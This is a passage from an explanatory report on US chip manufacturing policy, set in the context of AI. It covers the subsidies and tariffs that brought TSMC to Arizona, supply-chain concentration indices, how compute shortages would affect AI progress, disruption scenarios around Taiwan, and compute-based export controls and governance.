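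Wu and Liu put the combined plans of TSMC and Intel in Maricopa County at about $300 billion and estimate that the companies had carried out less than a quarter of them by the end of 2025. The three TSMC fabs that are furthest along are all part of the $65 billion plan that the grants supported. The later pledges are recent, and the companies may still carry them out.

### Tariffs on chips, and the deal with Taiwan

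Like a grant that lowers the cost of producing chips at home, a tariff that raises the cost of importing them favors domestic production. President Trump began threatening tariffs on Taiwanese chips in January 2025, about five weeks before TSMC's $100 billion pledge that March.

For most of 2025 the tariffs on chips remained a threat. When Trump imposed tariffs on most imports in April, he exempted semiconductors, and days later he also exempted computers, servers and smartphones. His administration opened an investigation under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. In August he announced a 100% tariff on chips, with an exemption for companies building in the United States, but he did not put it into effect that year.

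In January 2026 Trump imposed a much narrower tariff of 25% on certain advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI308. It exempted chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses, so it applied mainly to accelerators that passed through the United States on their way to buyers abroad, particularly in China. The order left open the possibility of broader chip tariffs later.

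The exemption makes sense for a president who, according to PBS News' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion* (2026), "has staked his economic policy" on growth in AI. A 25% tariff would add $7,500 to the price of a $30,000 accelerator. American fabs could not have supplied a substitute, because even the dies made in Arizona needed packaging in Asia.

The United States and Taiwan announced their trade deal the day after the January order. Taiwanese companies were to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government was to guarantee another $250 billion in credit. In return, the United States agreed to lower its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15% and to let chipmakers that build plants in America import a limited amount free of Section 232 tariffs. The limit is 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity during construction and 1.5 times once it is complete.

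The tariff allowance gives a chipmaker a reason to build in the United States even if most of its production stays in Taiwan. But it saves money only on chips that would otherwise face a tariff, and the January order had already exempted most AI chips for American use. For TSMC's AI business, the deal was therefore mainly protection against tariffs that might come later.

The U.S. Department of Commerce presents TSMC's July 2026 pledge as a result of the deal. This is weak evidence because the department helped negotiate the deal and wants the credit. On the day of the pledge, TSMC also raised its 2026 sales growth forecast to more than 40%, according to a headline beside Focus Taiwan's *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026). A company growing that fast needs new fabs, whether in the United States or elsewhere.

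### Did tariffs work better than grants?

In a March 2025 speech asking Congress to get rid of the CHIPS Act, Trump argued that chipmakers did not need grants because they would build in America to avoid tariffs. The timing of TSMC's investments gives this argument some support. Its two largest increases came after the tariff threats began, and neither came with a new grant. A broad tariff could also be a stronger incentive than the tax credit. On a wafer of 4nm chips that sells for $18,500, a 25% tariff would come to about $4,600, while a 35% credit is worth roughly $2,300 per wafer at a busy fab.

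But TSMC's pledges do not show that tariffs can replace subsidies, because TSMC has never had to choose where to build with tariffs but no subsidies. The tax credit was available throughout, and Trump signed the law that raised it to 35%.

Intel's experience also counts against the claim. A tariff on chips from Taiwan should help Intel more than anyone, because its main rival makes nearly all its chips there. Yet in July 2025, despite the threat of one, Intel was still short of customers for its Ohio fab. Samsung is a possible exception, because the threat may have made a Texas fab more attractive to Tesla, which signed its contract with Samsung that same month.

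AI demand better explains the pace of investment. TSMC brought forward its second Arizona fab because customers wanted more chips, and Wei said the schedule of the July 2026 investment would depend on the market. If AI companies cut their orders, a tariff would give TSMC little reason to finish fabs it could not fill.

However, demand does not explain why TSMC chose Arizona. Most AI companies would accept accelerator dies from Taiwan, where TSMC is building 13 advanced plants at the same time. Chodorow-Reich's suggestion about 2021, that demand determines how much a chipmaker builds and policy affects where, fits here too. Most plausibly, the subsidies and worries about Taiwan together brought TSMC to Arizona, and tariffs added a reason to put later fabs there. No one has good evidence for the percentage of investment the subsidies caused, but the CHIPS Act certainly did not cause all $265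 billion and very probably caused some of it.

### Japan and Europe

In 2022 Japan's government also agreed to pay TSMC up to 476 billion yen, about 40% of the cost of the company's first fab in Kumamoto. The American offer at the time was similar, with a grant of about 10% of TSMC's planned investment and a 25% tax credit. TSMC began construction in Kumamoto a year later than in Arizona, but both fabs started volume production at the end of 2024. This comparison somewhat overstates Japan's advantage, because the Kumamoto fab makes older chips with simpler processes.

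The Japanese subsidy probably caused much of the investment it supported, since TSMC had no fab in Japan before and little commercial reason to rush into making older chips. But the joint venture was losing money by December 2025, and a subsidy that gets a fab built does not guarantee it enough customers.

The European Union set a harder target in its Chips Act of 2023, which aims to mobilise up to €43 billion and double Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030 (Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains*). If world production doubles by then, Europe would have to quadruple its own. In 2025 the EU's auditors said the EU was very unlikely to reach the target, citing a European Commission forecast of 11.7% for 2030.

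Intel has since cancelled its €30 billion fab in Magdeburg, even though Germany had offered to pay about a third of the cost, and Wolfspeed has dropped its plans for a plant in Ensdorf. Salkić and colleagues take this as a sign that money alone is not enough. Two failed projects are weak evidence, and both companies were in financial trouble. But TSMC is going ahead with a fab for car and industrial chips in Dresden, and Germany is covering about half the cost. Bosch, Infineon and NXP each own 10% of that fab and plan to use its chips, whereas Intel never found enough customers for Magdeburg.

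## How far AI capability depends on a few factories

Governments in America, Europe and Asia subsidise fabs partly because so few companies can make advanced chips. Economists measure this kind of dependence with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). It squares each supplier's share of a market, adds up the squares and multiplies the sum by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

A single supplier gives 10,000, and ten equal suppliers give 1,000. American competition authorities regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

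HBM, for example, has three suppliers. If their shares are 57%, 22% and 21%, the squares add up to 0.4174, and multiplying by 10,000 gives an index of 4,174. The economist Piyush Akimitsu reports that index in *Artificial Intelligence*, and a share of about 57% for the largest supplier. The table shows other markets from the same paper. Its third column divides 10,000 by the index to give the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index.

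| Market | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | About 1,150 | 8.7 | 19% |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 | 63% for the top three |
| Chip design software | 2,030 | 4.9 | 74% for the top three |
| HBM | 4,174 | 2.4 | About 57% |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | 8,100 | 1.2 | 90% (TSMC) |
| Gallium | 9,804 | 1.0 | 99% (China) |
| EUV lithography machines | 10,000 | 1.0 | 100% (ASML) |

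The figure for AI models is the least reliable. It comes from OpenRouter, a service developers use to access many companies' models, and leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly, so the real market is probably more concentrated. The figures for chips are more reliable, since nobody disputes that ASML is the only seller of EUV machines or that TSMC does most of the packaging.

The index depends on whether one counts companies or countries. Two of the three HBM suppliers are South Korean, so HBM's index by home country would be about 6,600. The index also doesn't measure how soon a stoppage would reduce supply. If ASML stopped delivering machines, existing fabs could keep working until they ran out of spare parts, but they could not expand. If TSMC stopped packaging, shipments of most leading accelerators would end within weeks. Packaging is therefore the more urgent risk, although its index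 is lower.

### Higher prices or lost supply?

Akimitsu argues that a chokepoint in chipmaking threatens AI mainly through lost supply. If a manufacturer keeps using the same amount of an input, a price rise adds to its costs in proportion to the input's share of them:

rise in total cost = input's share of cost × rise in input's price

TSMC has reportedly considered raising the price of CoWoS, its advanced packaging, by 20%. Packaging is about 15% of the cost of an accelerator's parts, so the rise would add only 3% to that cost and would barely affect Nvidia. But without packaging, Nvidia would have no accelerators to sell.

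The car-chip shortage supports the argument. CNAS cites an estimate that the shortage cost carmakers $210 billion in 2021, when nearly finished cars sat without chips that cost a few dollars. That is about $22,000 for each of the 9.5 million vehicles lost that year, close to the price of a small car, so the estimate is probably of lost sales rather than lost profit.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounts for 63% of the cost of an accelerator's parts, so doubling its price would raise that cost by 63%, or about $2,200 for a chip with $3,480 of parts. Nvidia could absorb the increase because its accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars, but makers of cheap phones and laptops have no such margin. The recent jump in DRAM prices hurt them even though they could still buy memory, and in a shortage, high prices also determine which buyers go without.

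Chinese export controls have partly tested Akimitsu's main example, gallium. China began to require export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. The price outside China rose sharply, yet the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025. The ban covered only the United States, and most accelerators come from Taiwan, so this growth does not show that the industry could do without gallium. Gallium also goes mostly into power chips and optical parts, which data centres need, and is not a main ingredient of silicon logic dies.

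So the argument holds well for packaging and lithography, and for AI companies more than for other chip buyers.

### What more computing power buys

AI companies use chips to train models, run experiments and serve finished models to customers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much extra computing power in training adds to a model's capability. They combined 1,324 test results from 179 models into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

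Their model of capability is

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, k is about 0.168, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of compute adds the same amount. With the same algorithms, ten times as much compute adds 0.39, about eight months of progress at the usual pace. Half as much compute takes away 0.12, or about two and a half months. The estimate of k is shaky, since it comes from only twelve of Meta's Llama models.

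A single training run needs only a small share of the world's chips. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, disclosed that it had trained most of that year's models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capability, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on statements by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish.

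Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 companies had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and that OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million. The run would need about 2% of OpenAI's chips.

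Most of the other chips run experiments and serve customers, so a company short of chips can usually still train its next model but has to cut back elsewhere. According to CNAS, it can tighten usage limits, raise prices, do less research, or settle for smaller models or a worse product. Anthropic, for instance, introduced stricter limits on Claude use at peak hours. The number of chips therefore limits how many people and AI agents can use a model at least as much as it limits how good the model is.

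### How far better algorithms can replace chips

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, though the range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold one. If training compute stayed constant, better algorithms alone would still raise capability by about 0.3 a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. That is a little over half the usual 0.55.

The Anthropic disclosure suggests that algorithms may matter even more than that. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years and that outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute were typically too high. If companies used less compute than outsiders assumed, algorithms must explain more of the improvement. However, the disclosure covers only "most" of the year's models, so the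 strongest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, as a commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out.

But Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. There is no contradiction, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this:

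software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under this formula, a company that doubled its researchers, human or AI, without adding chips would speed up progress by only 46%. The exponents are assumptions rather than measurements, but researchers cannot find out which ideas work without chips.

Some algorithms also help more with more compute. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in which a new design saves about 10% in a small training run but makes a very large run four times as efficient. A company limited to small runs would miss most of that gain. Davidson thinks this has little effect on AI companies' measurements of their progress, because the companies probably measure it every few months at close to their current scale.

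The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-known case of progress with few chips. According to Epoch AI, it trained its V3 model with 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 weakened to comply with American export rules. Meta had used 30.8 million chip-hours on the H100 for its largest Llama 3.1 model. However, DeepSeek's most useful innovations were ones that work best at large scale. Better algorithms are a good substitute for chips in training one model, but a poorer one over several years of research. Efficiency has not reduced the demand for chips so far, because people find more uses for AI as it gets cheaper.

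### If nine-tenths of new chips stopped arriving

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, so a reasonable first guess is that losing it would cut new supply by 90%. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. At that rate, the world's installed computing power would normally rise from 1 to 2.3 in a year. With 90% of the increase lost, it would reach only 1.13, about half as much. AI services would not stop, because existing chips would keep running.

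The growth rate of 2.3-fold a year is at the low end of estimates. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and puts growth for all major designers' chips at 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

| Normal growth in a year | Growth with 90% less new supply | Computing power compared with a normal year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold | 1.13-fold | 49% |
| 2.5-fold | 1.15-fold | 46% |
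| 3-fold (2025) | 1.20-fold | 40% |
| 3.3-fold | 1.23-fold | 37% |

The faster the industry is growing, the more it loses, and the loss compounds. If the surviving suppliers added another 0.13 in the second year, the total would reach 1.26, compared with 5.29 if it had kept growing 2.3-fold a year.

The example assumes that no chips wear out. If owners had to retire 13% of them during the year, computing power would not grow. The example also assumes that the surviving 10% of supply can go into accelerators. This is optimistic, because Nvidia would have to redesign its dies for Samsung's or Intel's process, which can take a year or more.

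If deliveries of AI chips stopped, the number in use could keep rising for a while, because owners need time to install chips after they buy them. Epoch AI estimates that perhaps 16 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents were running at the end of 2025. Had deliveries stopped then, the working total could still have risen by 25% over the following months.

The effect on capability is less certain. If training compute grows in step with total computing power, the formula of Ho and colleagues gives a normal rise in capability of about 0.44 in the year, and about 0.32 after the cut-off if algorithms improve as fast as before. But algorithms would probably improve more slowly. With half the expected research compute, Tadepalli's formula gives 27% slower software progress, which would reduce the rise in capability to about 0.24. So the cut-off might slow progress by a quarter to a half in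 its first year. The larger figure is too pessimistic for the year as a whole, because the gap in research compute would open gradually.

The leading AI companies might not slow down even that much. Epoch AI estimates that the five with the most computing power used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. If they outbid other users and doubled their share, their computing power would grow to 2.26 times its previous level, almost as fast as it normally grows. Universities, smaller AI companies and ordinary businesses would face most of the shortage. The leaders could double their share only once, and long contracts would slow the process.

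### What a blockade or war around Taiwan would do

Most published estimates of the damage from a war over Taiwan are in dollars rather than chips. A Bloomberg study found that a war there between the United States and China would cut world GDP by more than 8% and cost the European Union about $2 trillion in the first year (TechNews, *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球，歐盟首年經損 2 兆美元*, 2026). Raymond Greene, who heads the American Institute in Taiwan, the de facto US embassy, said the economic cost could exceed that of the Second World War (Focus Taiwan, *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's*, 2026). Both estimates include far more than chips, such as lost trade with China.

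The number of chips the world would lose depends mostly on whether the fabs survive and keep their electricity. In the mildest case, a blockade stops flights for a month but the fabs keep running. Chips are small and light, so TSMC could store them until flights resumed, and customers would get them a month late.

A power cut would be much worse, because it can ruin the wafers in the machines. Suppose the fabs lose power for one month and every unfinished wafer has to be scrapped. Turning a blank wafer into a finished accelerator takes about half a year, so the first new accelerators would arrive roughly seven months after the power failed. If a war destroyed the fabs, replacing them would take three to five years, based on TSMC's figures for building a fab and bringing it to full output. It would take longer if many of its engineers had died or fled.

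Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, has warned that a disruption of Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economics ministry dismissed the concern and said the island's chip supply chain was resilient (Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026)). Both have a stake in the question, since Gelsinger campaigns for American chip subsidies and the ministry wants to keep customers. But Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and in a long blockade its stocks could only delay a shortage.

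A blockade would also be expensive for China. About $1.3 trillion of Chinese trade passes through the Taiwan Strait, including 58% of the country's imports by sea, according to a CSIS study described in *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (IANS, 2026). That gives Beijing a reason to hesitate, though governments have started wars at great cost to their own economies.

### What American plants could replace

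In an emergency, TSMC's first Arizona fab could supply the logic for about 220,000 to 660,000 accelerators a month if Apple and the other customers gave up their capacity there. This assumes 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month and the earlier example's 22 accelerators per wafer. For comparison, TSMC's CoWoS lines could package about 2 million accelerators a month at the end of 2026. The accelerators using Arizona logic would be from the Blackwell generation, because the fab cannot make 3nm dies for Rubin.

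The dies would still need packaging, however, and the United States has no plant yet for CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging process. Several of the contractors that might do the work are also Taiwanese. Intel's EMIB packaging is the most likely stopgap, but Nvidia would have to redesign its packages for it.

| Input | United States, December 2026 | United States around 2030, if plans hold |
|---|---|---|
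| Logic | 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month at 4nm, plus Intel's 18A | Perhaps 60,000 a month at 3nm and 4nm, with 2nm starting |
| CoWoS-type packaging | No TSMC or Amkor plant open | Both phases of Amkor's plant; no firm date for TSMC's |
| HBM | No large new plant open | SK Hynix packaging in Indiana; more DRAM from Micron |

By around 2030, TSMC's first two Arizona fabs could together supply the logic for about 1.3 million accelerators a month if they made nothing else. Packaging them all would take about 90,000 CoWoS wafers a month, more than the 66,000 that TSMC could process worldwide at the end of 2025. Neither Amkor nor TSMC has said how many wafers its Arizona packaging lines will handle. If the total were 20,000 a month, the United States could package 300,000 accelerators a month, about 8% of what TSMC could package with the 260,000 wafers a month it plans for 2028.

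President Trump has said he expects the United States to have 50% of chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029. This is very unlikely for the most advanced chips, because TSMC plans to put only about 30% of its capacity at 2nm and below in Arizona and has given no date for doing so.

Taiwan supplies more than chips and packaging. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 partners there, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. AMD's rival system depends on Taiwanese server makers such as Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec. Server assembly is easier to move than chip fabrication, but the partners would all have to move at once.

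### What would still come from abroad

Even a complete set of American plants would need foreign machines and materials. EUV machines come only from the Netherlands. The 300,000 accelerators a month in the example would need 2.4 million stacks of HBM, most of which would probably still come from South Korea. Cytera concludes that the United States will never be entirely self-sufficient in chips and has to work with its allies.

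China, which is not a US ally, is the main supplier of several raw materials used to make chips. It produces 87% of the world's silicon metal, which companies refine into the pure silicon for wafers, and 79% of its tungsten, which fabs use in wiring. Moving a fab from Taiwan to Arizona does not change these shares.

Still, the index scores probably overstate the danger from these minerals. The world produced only about 909 tonnes of gallium in 2025, which would fit on some 40 lorries, so a government could store several years' supply. Gallium is not geologically rare, and it is a by-product of refining bauxite into alumina. Western refiners handle about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current production. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped making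 gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. A subsidy could bring that production back for far less than the price of a fab, though a new plant would need protection from the same competition.

A stockpile could not make up for the loss of ASML or SK Hynix. Accelerator designers could store high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SK Hynix makes, but HBM makers can barely meet current demand, and each generation of accelerators needs a newer type.

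### Control over who gets advanced chips

Concentration in the chip industry also gives a few governments power over who can build advanced AI. The United States has the most, because Nvidia is American and nearly every leading-edge fab uses American tools or software. Its export rules can require a licence even for a chip made in Taiwan, if the factory used American technology. The Netherlands controls exports of EUV machines and has not let ASML sell them to China. South Korea and Taiwan could block their own exports, but have mostly followed US rules.

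US export controls affect who gets chips, but buyers who expect a restriction can stock up before it starts. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024 alone, just before American restrictions closed that market. At eight stacks per accelerator, that was enough for about 875,000 of them.

Chip scarcity makes export controls more valuable to American companies. CNAS reports that in March 2026, when uncertainty over the rules held up H200 sales to China, Nvidia moved TSMC capacity to its Rubin chips, which American companies had already ordered. To make smuggling harder, CNAS wants chips to have location verification. One method is to time a chip's response to a server in a known place. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. CNAS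 also supports Pax Silica, an American initiative to coordinate chip supply chains among allies.

Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and should not make it easier for China to catch up. The company competes with Chinese AI developers, so it would benefit from tighter export controls whether or not they improved security.

Some researchers want to use chips to govern AI more broadly. Chips are much easier to count or confiscate than algorithms. Few suppliers can make them, a government can deny them to a company, and data centres full of them are hard to hide. A government could therefore require companies to report large training runs, or several governments could agree to limit such runs and inspect each other's data centres.

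Rules and agreements based on training compute need a threshold, and the appropriate threshold keeps falling as algorithms improve. California's SB 53, an AI safety law, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic says this threshold misses some very capable models, and has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) calls Anthropic's disclosure bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, because dangerous models may soon need too few chips for inspectors to track.

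If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model that takes 32,000 H100s for 90 days now will take about 900 for 90 days in two years. Inspectors would easily notice a cluster of 32,000 chips, but a great many data centres have 900. The sixfold rate is uncertain, and at the bottom of the range of estimates the problem would disappear.

Limits on chips would still restrict how many copies of a model someone could run and how much research they could do, so they are better suited to slowing a whole country's AI industry than to stopping one group from training one model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed setting limits partly by how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, which measures the model instead of the chips. Kaplan is open to the idea but notes that this measure misses what the model learns in the second stage, when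 companies train it to solve problems and carry out tasks.

### What changes if the fabs move to America

Moving fabs to the United States would barely change Washington's legal control over chip exports, because American rules already cover what TSMC makes in Taiwan for Chinese customers. Since TSMC would own the new fabs, the concentration index would fall when measured by country but stay the same when measured by company. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic production at 92%, which alone contributes about 8,500 points to the country index. If 30 percentage points of that share moved to a country that had none before, the two countries would together contribute about 4,700 points.

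The main gain from making chips in the United States is security. China could not blockade a fab in Arizona, and in a crisis the American government could decide which customers got the fab's chips. The United States would also depend less on Taiwan's cooperation, but it would still need the Netherlands for lithography and South Korea for memory. Either country might be less willing to enforce American export rules if it thought the United States was using subsidies and tariffs to take over its industry.

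Taiwan loses some of the bargaining power that the United States gains. Many Taiwanese see the chip industry as a form of protection, because other countries have a reason to defend a supplier they cannot replace. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) examine the related idea that chokepoints such as ASML's machines might deter a war over Taiwan. If most accelerators came from Arizona, an American president might be less willing to risk a war for the island. But American plants will finish perhaps only 8% of the world's accelerators around 2030, so losing Taiwan would still be a disaster for American AI companies.

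China's aims in Taiwan probably depend much less on chips. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that Beijing wanted unification long before the AI boom, and that Chinese regulators are considering banning companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using overseas foundries, including TSMC. A government that mainly wanted Taiwan's fabs would have little reason to stop its own companies from using them. The same policy could make a war less damaging to China's AI industry than to America's, at least in lost chips.

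Each new American export restriction gives Chinese companies more reason to buy from domestic chipmakers, even if the chips are worse. Without EUV machines, those chipmakers will find it hard to match TSMC. But if they eventually make enough good accelerators for the Chinese market, export controls will give the United States much less control over China's AI industry, whether TSMC's fabs are in Tainan or in Phoenix.
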